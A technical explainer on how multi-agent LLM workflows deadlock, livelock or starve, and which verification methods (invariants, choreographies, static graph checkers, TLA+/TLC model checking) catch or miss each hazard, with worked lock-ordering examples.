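# Deadlock, livelock and starvation in multi-agent LLM workflows: which hazards safety checks catch and which they miss

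## Three ways a workflow stops making progress, and why safety differs from liveness

A multi-agent LLM workflow splits one task among several large language model (LLM) agents that can call tools. The agents run at the same time and exchange messages or share resources such as files, locks and queues. The workflow can stop making progress in three ways without a crash or an error message. In deadlock, the agents all wait on each other. In livelock, they keep acting but the work doesn't advance. In starvation, one agent waits forever while the others keep working. *Stall* is the general word for all three.

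Computer scientists worked out most of the theory of stalls for operating systems and other concurrent programs long before language models, and it applies to agents almost unchanged. A check that finds one kind of stall can miss another completely because safety and liveness are different kinds of requirement.

In one example workflow, a developer agent edits and merges code, and a continuous-integration (CI) agent builds and tests it. One lock guards the repository they share, and another guards the build server. A lock is a token that only one agent can hold at a time; any other agent that asks for it has to wait. The developer takes the repository lock, edits, takes the build-server lock as well, merges, and releases both. The CI agent takes the two locks in the opposite order. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this ordering fault in a larger workflow whose coordination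 rules a language model had written.

Often one agent gets both locks and finishes, and then the other does the same. But suppose the CI agent locks the build server while the developer holds the repository lock and is still editing. The developer will then request the build server, and the CI agent will request the repository. Neither will release its lock until it gets the other one, so neither can proceed.

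### States, steps and interleavings

Checking a workflow begins with describing its *state* at a given moment, which consists of how far each agent has got in its *protocol* (the step-by-step rules for sending and receiving messages and for taking and releasing locks), who holds each lock, and which messages are unread in each queue. A *step* is one indivisible change to the state by one agent, such as taking a lock or sending a message. An *execution* is the sequence of states in a run. The state leaves out a model's reasoning between steps, which matters only through the time it takes and the step it ends in.

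*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) models concurrency by repeatedly picking any process and running one step of it. Each possible order of steps is an *interleaving*, and a test run exercises one of them. In the example, the first two steps can come in four orders: the developer takes both locks, the CI agent takes both, or each takes one, with either going first. If each takes one, deadlock follows. Listing every order soon becomes impractical as workflows grow. Two agents with ten steps each, none of which ever has to wait, have 184,756 interleavings, and a third such agent raises the number to more than five trillion.

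In ordinary software, the order of lock requests that causes deadlock may be rare, because a program can hold one lock for just a few milliseconds before it requests the next. LLM agents spend that interval on inference. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for agents, contrasts agent transactions that last seconds to minutes with database transactions that last about a millisecond. It concludes that under classical locking deadlocks become "routine rather than exceptional". Agents also read widely, searching whole repositories or listing entire namespaces, so each agent locks more objects and blocks more of the others.

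### Deadlock

A deadlock is a state in which agents wait on each other and none of them can move. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, a survey of the problem in operating systems, gave four conditions that must all hold for one to arise:

1. *Mutual exclusion.* Agents claim exclusive control of the resources they need. Only one agent can hold the repository lock.
2. *Wait for.* Agents keep what they have while they wait for more. The developer does not give up the repository while it waits for the build server.
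3. *No preemption.* Nobody can take a resource away from an agent that has not finished with it.
4. *Circular wait.* The agents form a closed chain in which each holds something that the next one wants.

If there is only one copy of each resource, as in the example, and the other three conditions hold, a circle of waiting is both necessary and sufficient for deadlock. It is no longer sufficient when a resource has several interchangeable copies. With three identical build servers, for example, a circle could form and still dissolve because an agent outside it might release a server.

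Since deadlock needs all four conditions, a designer can prevent it by removing any one. Mutual exclusion usually has to stay, because two agents cannot safely rewrite the same file at once. Coffman and colleagues report three ways to remove the others. An agent can request everything it will need at the start, release what it holds whenever a request is refused, or acquire resources in a fixed order that every agent follows. If both agents in the example always took the repository first, no circular wait could form. Xia and colleagues repaired their version by removing the second lock from each role, which is even simpler where the task allows it.

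A supervisor could preempt an agent by seizing its lock, but the harm depends on what the agent loses. Coffman and colleagues observed that taking a processor away from a task does little harm, because the system can save a few registers and restore them later, while preemption that destroys progress may have to be ruled out. An LLM agent halfway through a set of edits is closer to the second case, because its files may be inconsistent and a restart throws away minutes of inference.

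Deadlock also becomes certain before any agent starts waiting. Once the developer holds the repository and the CI agent holds the build server, their protocols make deadlock unavoidable, but both may keep working for several minutes until each asks for its second lock. The last activity in the log can therefore come after the mistake that caused the deadlock. Once both agents are waiting, an operator sees live processes, no failures and no new log lines.

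In a *partial deadlock*, agents that need neither lock can keep working, as Coffman and colleagues noted of tasks in an operating system. If a research agent is still summarising papers, the dashboard will show activity even though the developer and the CI agent are blocked.

Agents can also get stuck waiting for messages without forming a cycle. Xia and colleagues describe a workflow for writing a survey paper in which a data analyst agent answers one request from each researcher and then exits. A reviewer sends one researcher's section back for revision, and that researcher asks the analyst for new figures after the analyst has exited. The researcher waits for the figures, the reviewer waits for the revised section, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval. A search for cycles among lock holders would find nothing, because the chain of waiting ends at an agent that is no longer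 running. Coffman's conditions describe deadlock over resources that agents take and give back. For messages, it is safer to check more broadly whether the workflow can reach a state in which work remains and no agent can take a step.

### Livelock and starvation

In a *livelock*, the agents keep taking steps but the work does not advance. A careless fix for deadlock can cause one. Suppose the developer and the CI agent each release everything after a refusal. Each takes its first lock, finds the other lock taken, releases its own, waits for the same interval and starts again. If they stay in step, they can repeat this forever. The design of the lock tool can also determine which hazard occurs. In the original circular wait, the agents wait silently if lock calls block, but keep retrying if the calls return "busy" and their instructions are to retry.

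Livelock can also occur without locks. A writer agent submits a draft, a reviewer agent rejects it, the writer revises, and the reviewer rejects it again. The protocol allows every message, and every step is new. Xia and colleagues treat such loops as legitimate business logic, since a reviewer may have good reasons to keep rejecting drafts. Whether the loop is a livelock depends on what counts as progress, which someone has to define separately because the protocol doesn't. The operator sees new log entries and a growing token bill, but no more tasks being finished.

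In *starvation*, one agent waits forever while the system as a whole makes progress. For example, three developer agents might compete for one repository lock, which goes to whichever agent asks first once it is free. Two of them run on a fast model. The third reasons for longer before each request and finds the lock taken every time. Total output may look healthy, so the operator may be late to notice that the third agent's work never arrives.

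In a deadlock, according to Back's lecture slides *Deadlock*, no scheduling policy would allow progress. Starvation is different, because the developer could proceed if events were ordered so that it got the lock once. Different timing would also help the two agents that keep releasing and retrying, but no scheduler can make the reviewer approve a draft.

All three stalls look at first like slow work. An agent that has been silent for five minutes may be deadlocked, or it may be thinking. An operator can confirm a deadlock by checking which agents hold which resources and which ones they are waiting for. Livelock and starvation can't be confirmed from a log with the same certainty, however long the log is, because the next draft might pass or the next release of the lock might go to the slow agent.

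### Safety and liveness

Lamport divided the requirements on concurrent programs into *safety properties*, which state that something will not happen, and *liveness properties*, which state that something must happen. Safety generalises the older requirement that a single-process program never stops with a wrong answer, and liveness generalises the requirement that it does stop. Lamport later explained that both requirements needed a wider form because few multiprocess algorithms were designed to terminate. The wording that most people now know, "something bad never happens" and "something good eventually does happen", is in Owicki and Lamport (1982).

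For the software team, "two agents never hold the repository lock at once" is a safety property, and "every agent that asks for the lock eventually gets it" is a liveness property.

The informal wording leaves room for argument about what counts as a thing that happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made it exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and if a program terminates they repeat its final state for ever. A property is then simply a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. Let $S$ be the set of states, $S^*$ the finite sequences of states and $S^\omega$ the infinite ones, and write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of an execution $\sigma$. A property $P$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma \in S^\omega$,

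$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta \in S^\omega : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P .$$

In words: if an execution violates the property, then some finite beginning of it is already beyond repair, whatever comes next. Once two agents have held the repository lock together, no later good behaviour undoes it. Liveness is the opposite case, in which no finite beginning is ever beyond repair:

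$$\forall \alpha \in S^* \;\; \exists \beta \in S^\omega : \; \alpha\beta \in P .$$

However long an agent has waited for the lock, one can write down a continuation in which it gets the lock.

The continuation $\beta$ may be any sequence of states, including one the workflow could not produce. So a liveness property remains a liveness property even for a workflow that has deadlocked and will never satisfy it. Someone who knows the protocol can work out that nothing more will happen, but the record of past states does not by itself refute the property. A tester can therefore refute a safety property with one bad run, but cannot decide a liveness property with any finite run.

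Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Every review request gets an answer" is a liveness property, but "every review request gets an answer within ten minutes" is a safety property if the state includes a clock, because nothing that happens later can repair the violation once a request is still unanswered at minute eleven. Lamport remarked that for real programs it is not enough to prove that something eventually happens, and that one wants it to happen within a reasonable length of time. However, with the deadline, an agent that would have answered at minute twelve also violates the property.

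Many requirements combine safety and liveness. In "The merge eventually happens, and never before the tests pass," the first clause is a liveness property and the second is a safety property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Someone who checks only one of the two may still describe the result as if they had checked both.

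### Why invariants cannot guarantee progress

The usual tool for safety is the *invariant*, a statement that holds in every reachable state. Lamport illustrated it with a producer that puts messages into a buffer and a consumer that takes them out. If the buffer has room for $b$ messages and currently holds $n$, the invariant is $0 \le n \le b$. The proof has two parts: the statement is true at the start, and any step from a permitted state leads to another permitted state. (The invariant may need strengthening before this second part goes through.)

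That argument holds even if no step ever takes place. A producer and a consumer that both stay idle with an empty buffer satisfy $0 \le n \le b$ forever. More generally, an invariant must be true in the initial state, so a workflow that never leaves its initial state satisfies every invariant that a working version with the same start satisfies. Adding more invariants therefore cannot rule out the idle workflow.

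Some checks are especially easy to satisfy in this way because they apply only to workflows that reach the end. Xia and colleagues, for example, verify that no lock remains taken when the agents terminate and that every message queue is empty once all the agents have completed. These conditions catch real cleanup mistakes, but a workflow that never finishes meets them automatically.

One invariant appears to be about progress: "in every reachable state, either the work is finished or some agent can take a step". It rules out the deadlock in which the developer and the CI agent each hold a lock the other needs. It does not rule out an agent that repeatedly checks an empty queue, because each check is a step. It also allows a partial deadlock, as long as at least one agent can still take a step.

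### The two meanings of deadlock freedom

Authors disagree about whether deadlock freedom is a safety or a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider list it as a safety property, with deadlock as the bad thing that must not happen. Xia and colleagues also class it as safety, and say they do not check liveness properties such as guaranteed termination or freedom from starvation. Qin, Peressotti and Montesi (2026) class it as liveness in *Mech*, a machine-checked theory of programs that describe all participants' exchanges from one global viewpoint.

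Under the 1985 definitions, the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the trivial one that every execution satisfies. The two labels therefore cannot both be right for a single nontrivial property, so the name must cover two different requirements.

Freedom from deadlock can mean two things. The first is that no reachable state is stuck, with work left over and no possible next step. This is an invariant, and therefore a safety property, because a violation is a particular state reached after finitely many steps. The second is that the agents keep progressing, which is liveness. Lamport had the second meaning in mind in 1977. In his paper's section on liveness, he sets out to show that the producer and consumer cannot deadlock, and he proves that the numbers of messages sent and received grow without limit, which is a much stronger result than the absence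 of a stuck state.

On this reading the *Mech* heading does not fit its theorem. Qin and colleagues prove that every reachable network of participants that has not finished has a next transition, which is the invariant form. The difference is easy to overlook because in a workflow without loops, where every step uses up part of a finite script, an absence of stuck states does imply that the work gets finished, provided agents take the steps open to them. This implication does not hold for workflows with loops, and agent workflows are full of retries and revisions. Readers who see a workflow described as "deadlock-free" should find out which requirement was checked.

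### Fairness

Proving liveness also requires an assumption about which processes get to act. If any process may take the next step, the same process could take every step, and no other process would ever make progress. Lamport pointed out that such executions don't invalidate safety proofs, but that one must rule them out to prove liveness. The 1977 paper does so by considering only executions in which every process that has not halted takes infinitely many steps.

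Later practice distinguishes two strengths of fairness assumption. *Weak fairness* means that a step that stays possible is eventually taken. For example, a clerk who can post a letter at any moment of the day eventually posts it. *Strong fairness* means that a step that keeps becoming possible is eventually taken, even if it keeps becoming impossible in between. For example, a driver waiting to turn from a side road into heavy traffic, where gaps open and close, eventually gets out. Weak fairness does not guarantee this, because no gap stays open.

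The slow developer agent is in the same position as the driver. It can take the repository lock only while the lock is free, and it loses that chance each time another agent takes the lock. Weak fairness therefore allows the slow agent to starve. Strong fairness prevents this as long as the other agents keep releasing the lock, and a real system can provide the same guarantee by serving requests in the order they arrive. Neither assumption helps in a deadlock, because the waiting agents have no step they can take.

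With LLM agents, it also matters whose choices the assumption covers. A lock manager can guarantee the order in which it grants requests. But assuming that a reviewer agent will eventually approve a draft it could approve means predicting what a language model will do, and no scheduler can enforce that.

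## Describing the workflow and checking its structure

Checking a workflow requires a written description of it. The static part of that description, the *topology*, lists the agents, the resources they share, and who may send which messages to whom, but not the order in which anything happens. Some causes of stalls are already visible in the topology, such as a message addressed to an agent that does not exist. A designer can also choose a structure in which certain stalls cannot arise.

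### Writing down a topology

Xia and colleagues use a small JSON format with three lists: agents, resources and channels. In that format, the software team with a reviewer added looks like this:

```json
{
  "agents": [{"id": "developer"}, {"id": "reviewer"}, {"id": "ci"}],
  "resources": [
    {"id": "repository", "type": "Lock"},
    {"id": "build_server", "type": "Lock"}
  ],
  "channels": [
    {"id": "dev_to_rev", "from": "developer", "to": "reviewer",
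     "labels": ["review_request", "finished"]},
    {"id": "rev_to_dev", "from": "reviewer", "to": "developer",
     "labels": ["approved", "revise"]},
    {"id": "dev_to_ci", "from": "developer", "to": "ci",
     "labels": ["build", "finished"]},
    {"id": "ci_to_dev", "from": "ci", "to": "developer",
     "labels": ["passed", "failed"]}
  ]
}
```

A resource is either a lock or a counter. A counter starts at a fixed number and stands for something in limited supply. The drug discovery workflow in the TraceFix benchmark, for example, has seven agents, twelve channels, four locks on laboratory facilities, and a counter for the biological samples, which starts at eight.

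Each channel is a one-way queue that delivers messages in the order they were sent and may carry only the kinds of message listed in its labels. The queue has no size limit, so a send always succeeds, but a receive waits if the queue is empty. An agent can therefore get stuck waiting only for a lock, a unit from a counter, or a message.

The labels also give an early hint of loops. Most labels in the drug discovery workflow, such as "compound" and "approval", move work forward, but the project director can also send "retry" back to the chemist. Wherever a label sends work back, someone should ask what ends the loop.

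A validator checks the topology before the language model writes any step-by-step rules. It first compares the file with a schema. All three lists must be present, there must be at least one agent, and unknown fields are errors. Every resource must be a lock or a counter, and every channel needs a sender, a receiver and at least one explicit label. The validator then tests whether the parts fit together:

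- Every agent, resource or channel that the description refers to exists.
- Agents send and receive only in a channel's declared direction.
- No two channels and no two resources share a name.
- At most one channel runs from any given agent to any other, so that labels alone distinguish the messages between them.
- Every counter has a starting value of zero or more.

These rules catch clerical errors that would otherwise cause stalls. If a typo sent the CI agent's results to "develper", the developer agent would wait for them forever. But the rules do not require any agent to send the messages that the topology permits, or to still be running when a message arrives.

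### Acyclic task graphs

Some workflow structures exclude deadlock. The simplest is a directed acyclic graph, in which each node is a task, an arrow from one task to another means the first must finish before the second starts, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. *HeraSys* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs many users' LLM workflows on shared hardware and represents each workflow as such a graph. The paper claims that the system cannot deadlock because the graphs have no cycles, the scheduler considers only tasks whose predecessors have all finished, and it allocates resources atomically.

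The paper gives the argument in a few lines, which can be filled in as follows. From any unfinished task, we can step back to an unfinished predecessor, if it has one, and repeat. Because the graph is finite and has no cycles, this path ends at a task that is ready to run. That task holds no resources while it waits, since it gets everything it needs in one step or nothing at all. This removes the second of Coffman's four conditions, holding some resources while waiting for more. A running task does not wait for other tasks, so it finishes and frees its resources. Therefore, whenever work remains, either some task is running or every resource is free and a ready task can start.

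HeraSys merges identical tasks from different workflows. This could in principle join two acyclic graphs into one with a cycle, but the system's test for identity prevents it. HeraSys computes a task's signature from its operation, its inputs and the signatures of all its predecessors. Two tasks therefore match only if everything upstream of them matches too, so a task cannot match one of its own descendants.

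The argument assumes that every task terminates, that no task requires more than the hardware can supply, and that no task requests further resources after it starts. An LLM agent that takes a repository lock halfway through its task and then requests the build server is holding one resource while it waits for another, even if the task graph looks well ordered.

Many agent workflows don't fit an acyclic graph. A revision loop is a cycle, and a designer can remove it only by setting a maximum number of rounds and writing out each round as a separate task. Xia and colleagues recommend acyclic graphs when the dependencies are known in advance and agents don't compete for resources. They note that when agents share a set of files, each can have its own copy. That isn't possible when they share a laboratory instrument.

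Starvation is a separate matter, and here Li and colleagues offer only heuristics. Their scheduler ranks each ready task $v$, belonging to workflow $q$, by

$$\pi_v = \frac{\alpha}{\hat S_q + \epsilon} + \gamma\,\phi_v + \delta\, y_v ,$$

where $\hat S_q$ is the estimated time that the workflow still needs, $\phi_v$ measures how much later work depends on the task, and $y_v$ is 1 for the heavy tasks of long workflows and 0 otherwise. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the other Greek letters are weights. The first term favours workflows that are nearly done, which lowers average delay but pushes long ones back. To compensate, the last term raises the rank of heavy tasks, and the scheduler reserves a share of each resource for them (a fifth in the main experiments).

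This works well on average. With 100 concurrent requests, a scheduler that only favoured short workflows had a 99th-percentile delay 22.3% higher than the full system's. But no term in the formula grows while a task waits, so a workflow of medium length, too short to count as long, could wait forever behind a steady stream of slightly shorter ones. Li and colleagues say that a formal guarantee would need an extra term that rises with waiting time, which they leave as an option.

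### Deriving every agent's program from one script

Workflows with loops and two-way conversations need a different kind of structural guarantee. A *choreography* is a single program that sets out all exchanges among the participants. A compiler derives each participant's program from it, in a step called *endpoint projection*.

Qin and colleagues illustrate this with a shop that owes a customer money. In the first line of the script, the customer sends bank details to the shop, and in the second, the shop sends an invoice to the customer. The compiler turns the first line into a send in the customer's program and a receive in the shop's, and the second line into a send in the shop's program and a receive in the customer's. Because both halves of each exchange come from the same line, every receive has a matching send.

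Branches take more care. Suppose the shop decides whether the customer should pay, get a reimbursement or do nothing. The customer must behave differently in each case but cannot see the decision, so the shop must send a label identifying it. The compiler works out what the customer does in each branch and *merges* the results into one program that waits for the label and then acts on it. If the customer's behaviour differs between branches and the shop sends no label to distinguish them, the merge is undefined and the compiler rejects the script.

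This rule catches a common fault in agent workflows. Suppose a script has the developer go back to the reviewer after a failed build and stop after a successful one. The reviewer waits for another request in the first branch but has finished in the second. These two behaviours do not merge, so the script will not compile until the designer adds a "finished" message to the second branch to tell the reviewer to stop.

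*Mech*'s deadlock-freedom theorem covers every script that compiles and meets a few further conditions. Write $N$ for the *network* of derived programs, $\to$ for one step, $\to^*$ for any number of steps, and $\mathbf{0}$ for the network in which everyone has finished. Leaving out the notation for local memory and procedure definitions, the theorem is

$$N \to^* N' \;\text{ and }\; N' \neq \mathbf{0} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \exists N'' :\; N' \to N'' .$$

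It rules out stuck states, as does a theorem of the same form in *Mechanizing Choreographic Programs and Hoare Logic with State Transformers* (2026).

The script and all its procedures must be projectable and well formed. Being well formed means, for instance, that no participant sends a message to itself, and that every procedure call refers to a defined procedure and supplies the right number of distinct participants. A condition called coherence covers participants who have not yet entered a procedure that others have started. The model also assumes that messages are synchronous, so sender and receiver act in the same step, and that every local computation returns a value.

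The proof uses the script as a map of the network:

1. Whatever steps the network has taken, the script could have taken the same ones. Some remaining script $C'$ therefore describes the present state. (The network may contain leftover branches that $C'$ no longer mentions, but these never block a step.)
2. If the network has not finished, neither has $C'$.
3. An unfinished script always has a next step. Qin and colleagues prove this by induction on the structure of the script.
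4. Whatever step the script can take, the network can take too.

The proof assistant Lean 4 checked the whole development of more than 40,000 lines. The exercise showed that the semantics sketched in an existing textbook could deadlock. In one counterexample, a choice was assigned to a participant that took no part in either option, so no rule applied to the script.

The assumption about local computation is a strong one for LLM agents, because it fails if a model call hangs or an agent never sends a message its program prescribes. Synchronous messages are also a poor match for queues such as those in the TraceFix format. Qin and colleagues model a lock with a first-come-first-served choice. Of the five machine-checked theories they compare, three allow queued messages, but none of those three includes this choice.

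The theorem does not rule out starvation, even when all its conditions hold. In one of the paper's examples, two participants ask a third for access to a resource. The third grants the first request to arrive and refuses the other, and then the procedure starts again. The network can always take another step, but the same participant may win every round.

*Multiparty session types* are a closely related approach. Their global script describes only the communication, and a type checker compares each separately written program with its part of the script. Nobody can type-check a language model this way, so the guarantee has to come from the software around it. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) separates the coordination layer from the model calls and proves that this layer is free of deadlock, even for workflows generated at run time. *Concordat* (2026)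 enforces the model's session type at run time by changing what the model is offered on each turn.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with a general method for verifying arbitrary multi-agent topologies piece by piece. It treats deadlock checking for message protocols, using session types or similar models, as a tractable part of that problem.

### Static verifiers for workflow graphs

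Static verifiers extract a workflow's graph from its existing code, so a designer doesn't have to rewrite the workflow as a choreography. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically for four agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK). Each node is a step, such as a model call, tool call or human approval, and each edge is a permitted transition. The tool then runs six checks.

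| Check | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|
| Exit reachability | A path leads from the entry to every exit |
| Reverse reachability | From every node that the entry can reach, a path leads to some exit |
| Dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge |
| Router shape | Every edge leaving a router node has the type "conditional" |
| Human gate | At least one node is a human step; an optional version requires one on every path to a sensitive tool |
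| Tool declaration | Every tool node names at least one tool |

The first three concern progress. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step to an email workflow and forgets to connect it to the sending step, so ordinary emails stop there without an error. The dead-end check finds the fault and returns the path that leads to it. A test run would reveal the fault only if it included an ordinary email.

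Xavier and colleagues describe the reverse-reachability check as a check for livelock. It finds loops with no exit, such as the one in a brainstorming workflow from their test set, where the agents take turns forever. A loop with an exit passes, even if no agent ever takes it. The writer and reviewer who exchange drafts indefinitely pass the check because their graph contains an edge for approval.

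The model in *Agentproof* cannot represent deadlock between agents. An execution is a single path through the graph. An edge can have the type "parallel", but the model does not record which locks each branch holds or which messages it is waiting for, so the model cannot show the circular wait between the developer and the CI agent.

The tool also accepts rules about the order of events. For the rule "a -> F b" (after *a*, eventually *b*), the published automaton reports a violation only if *a* happens a second time before *b*, so it doesn't enforce the liveness property the rule appears to express. For example, if a rule says every review request must lead to a verdict, a workflow with a single request that never gets an answer passes. A version with a deadline counts steps rather than minutes, so a workflow that has stopped taking steps never reaches the deadline.

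Xavier and colleagues tested the checks on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, with between 5 and 12 nodes. The tool found all five that contained structural defects. The team had planted these faults, so the result measures detection, not how common such faults are in practice. The checks take about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes, which is fast enough to run them on every change. If a workflow adds agents while it runs, the earlier result no longer applies and the new graph needs to be checked.

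*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a different set of properties, in three layers. The first covers structure: whether every node is reachable, whether the edges are valid, and whether each step reads only variables that were available at the start or that a preceding step writes. The last check can reveal in advance that a workflow will stall because a step depends on data that nothing produces.

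The second layer attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each step and checks that earlier steps establish what later steps need. It assumes that a model can carry out a step successfully if the step's precondition holds. The third layer checks the record of an actual run for places where that assumption failed.

Workflows that passed verification scored 11.94% higher on average than those that failed, across two benchmarks and five models. These scores measure the quality of the work, not whether workflows stall. None of the three layers represents locks or agents that wait on each other, and the second assumes that each step is completed. For example, a reviewer whose postcondition is "the draft is approved" is assumed to have approved it.

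### One topology, two outcomes

The topology at the start of this section permits many protocols. Here is one that never gets stuck, provided the agents follow it:

- **Developer:** Take the repository lock, edit, and release it. Ask for a review and wait for the verdict. After "revise", start again. After "approved", ask for a build and wait for the result. After "failed", start again. After "passed", take the repository and then the build server, merge, release both, send "finished" to the other two agents, and stop.
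- **Reviewer:** Answer each review request with "approved" or "revise". Stop on "finished".
- **CI agent:** For each build request, take the repository and then the build server, run the tests, release both, and report the result. Stop on "finished".

The developer may still go round the loop forever, but some agent can always take a step until the work is done.

Changing only the reviewer's last rule, so that the reviewer stops after its first approval, can leave the workflow stuck. If the first approved build passes its tests, the code gets merged and nobody notices the fault. If the build fails, the developer fixes the code and asks for another review. The queue accepts the request, so the send succeeds, but the reviewer is no longer running to read it. The developer then waits for a verdict while the CI agent waits for a build request. Xia and colleagues found this fault in a workflow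 with three developers, where the reviewer stopped after three approvals even though a later setback could send any of the developers back for review.

A change in the order of steps can have the same effect. Suppose the reviewer's rule is restored, but the developer keeps the repository lock until the build result arrives instead of releasing it after editing. The CI agent needs that lock to run the tests, so it waits for the developer, who is waiting for the result. This time the first build request is enough to stop the work. A rule about the order in which agents take locks would not help, because only one lock is involved and the developer is waiting for a message.

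The validator accepts the same file in all three cases. Every message travels on a declared channel, in the right direction and with a permitted label, so a runtime monitor that checks only the topology would find nothing wrong either. Xia and colleagues validated each topology before model-checking its protocol, and 18 of their 48 protocols still needed repair, most often because of a deadlock.

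## Searching every interleaving for deadlocks and broken invariants

Finding faults that depend on the order of steps requires examining the possible orders. A *model checker* does this automatically by exploring every state that a finite model of the workflow can reach. If it finds a bad state, it returns a *counterexample*, the sequence of steps that leads there. For two agents and two locks, the whole search fits in a small table.

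### Two writers and two locks

Suppose two writer agents are preparing a paper. One lock guards the draft and another guards the figures. Writer 1 locks the draft and then the figures, and writer 2 locks them in the opposite order. A writer that holds both locks makes its edits, releases both in a single step and stops.

Each of the two writers is idle, holding one lock, holding both locks, or done, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. The numbers below are the fewest steps needed to reach each combination from the start.

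| | Writer 2 idle | Writer 2 holds figures | Writer 2 holds both | Writer 2 done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writer 1 idle** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Writer 1 holds draft** | 1 | 2 (deadlock) | impossible | 4 |
| **Writer 1 holds both** | 2 | impossible | impossible | 5 |
| **Writer 1 done** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Three combinations are impossible because both writers would hold the same lock. The workflow can reach the other 13. In one of them, two steps from the start, writer 1 holds the draft and writer 2 holds the figures. Each needs the lock the other holds, so neither can continue. The bottom-right combination also has no next step, but only because the work is finished.

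The workflow has only four complete executions. Two of them take six steps, with one writer getting both locks and finishing before the other begins. The other two end in the deadlock after two steps. The outcome depends on whether the same writer takes the first two steps. If writer 2 usually starts a few minutes after writer 1, repeated tests will pass.

If writer 2 also takes the draft first, the two writers can no longer hold one lock each. That leaves 12 reachable combinations, and only the finished one has no next step.

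### How a model checker searches

TLC is a model checker for TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the permitted transitions between them. Designers can write a protocol in PlusCal, which looks more like ordinary program code, and a translator turns it into TLA+. The two writers look like this in PlusCal:

```
--algorithm TwoWriters {
  variables draft = "free"; figures = "free";

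  process (Writer1 = "w1") {
    a1: await draft = "free";    draft := "w1";
    a2: await figures = "free";  figures := "w1";
    a3: draft := "free";         figures := "free";
  }
  process (Writer2 = "w2") {
    b1: await figures = "free";  figures := "w2";
    b2: await draft = "free";    draft := "w2";
    b3: figures := "free";       draft := "free";
  }
}
```

*A PlusCal User's Manual* (Lamport, 2017) defines a step as everything a process does between one label and the next. The labels here are `a1`, `b1` and so on. A step that contains `await` can run only when the `await` condition is true. The translator adds a variable that records which label each process has reached. For writer 1, its values are `a1`, `a2`, `a3` and `Done`, the four positions in the table.

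TLC then searches breadth-first:

1. Put the initial state in a queue.
2. Take the oldest state from the queue and work out every state that one step by any process can lead to.
3. If there is no such state and some process has not finished, report a deadlock.
4. Check the invariants in each new state, record which state it came from, and add it to the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

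Following the records back from a bad state gives the counterexample, which is usually short because a breadth-first search reaches nearby states before distant ones.

The search is feasible because TLC computes reachable states rather than executions, as Lamport's *Termination* stresses. What can happen next depends only on the current state, so TLC needs to examine each state only once, however many routes lead to it. Two ten-step agents that never wait have 184,756 interleavings but only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, and a third such agent raises the combinations only to 1,331. A loop that returns to a known state adds nothing to the queue, so the search can end even if the workflow could run forever.

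Labels matter for checking invariants as well as deadlocks. Suppose each writer looks for a lock file and creates it if it is missing. Looking and creating are separate tool calls, so the model needs a label for each. TLC then finds an execution in which both writers look, neither sees a file, and both create one, which breaks the invariant that at most one agent holds the lock. If the designer puts both actions under one label, the check passes even though the agents can still break the invariant.

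TLC also needs to distinguish finishing from getting stuck. The PlusCal translator adds a transition from the finished state back to itself, so that it has a next step and TLC does not report it as a deadlock. A model written directly in TLA+ lacks this transition unless its author includes it. In the mailing-list thread *Help with trivial spec*, Jeenu (2021) was uneasy about having to use TLC's `-deadlock` flag, which turns off the deadlock check. Stephan Merz replied that this is standard practice for algorithms that should terminate. But the flag hides real deadlocks as well as false alarms, so anyone relying on a clean TLC report needs to know which options were used.

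### A polling agent hides the deadlock

We can add a watcher agent that checks a message queue forever and never needs either lock. Its whole process is `p1: while (TRUE) { skip; }`. The model still has 13 reachable states because the watcher changes nothing, but the watcher can take a step in every state.

Lamport defines an algorithm as deadlocked only if no process can take a step. The watcher can still take one, so the state in which each writer holds one lock no longer counts as deadlock, and TLC reports no error even though the writers are still stuck. In operation, the watcher's log keeps growing, but the writers never finish the paper.

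Go, a programming language with lightweight threads that exchange messages over channels, has a similar gap. Its runtime aborts a program when every thread is blocked. Feio, Coelho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatically Detecting and Fixing Deadlocks in Go Code with GoDDAR* that this detector misses a partial deadlock as long as one thread can still run, and that it catches a global deadlock only after it has happened.

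Feio and colleagues' own tool analyses the channel operations before the program runs. It matches sends with receives until no more matches are possible, then reports any operation still waiting. This finds two stuck threads once the rest of the program has stopped. However, the tool stops exploring a path when a state recurs, and they treat endless message exchanges as livelocks that a deadlock search can safely omit. From that description, the tool would probably also miss two stuck threads if two others kept exchanging messages forever.

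The simplest remedy in TLC is to let the watcher stop. If its loop has a branch that ends the process, TLC also explores that branch and reaches a state in which the watcher is done and each writer holds one lock. No process can then take a step, so TLC reports a deadlock three steps from the start. For the same reason, an ordinary revision loop does not hide a partial deadlock elsewhere. It has an exit, which TLC explores even if a real reviewer would seldom take it. Monitors, heartbeat agents and supervisors that run forever can hide such a deadlock, so they are the ones to look for.

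A designer who wants to keep the watcher unchanged can add an invariant about the writers alone, such as "writer 1 is never at `a2` while writer 2 is at `b2`". This works well for a deadlock the designer already suspects. Checking groups of agents separately helps find unsuspected ones. Leaving out the watcher is safe because it shares nothing with the writers, but in most workflows an outside agent can cause or prevent a stall within the group. Attie, Bensalem and colleagues developed a criterion for local and global deadlocks that accounts for this outside influence. If small subsystems satisfy it, the whole system is free of deadlock. If they don't, the check moves on to larger subsystems, and a failure is conclusive only when the check covers the whole system.

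### From a task description to a checked protocol

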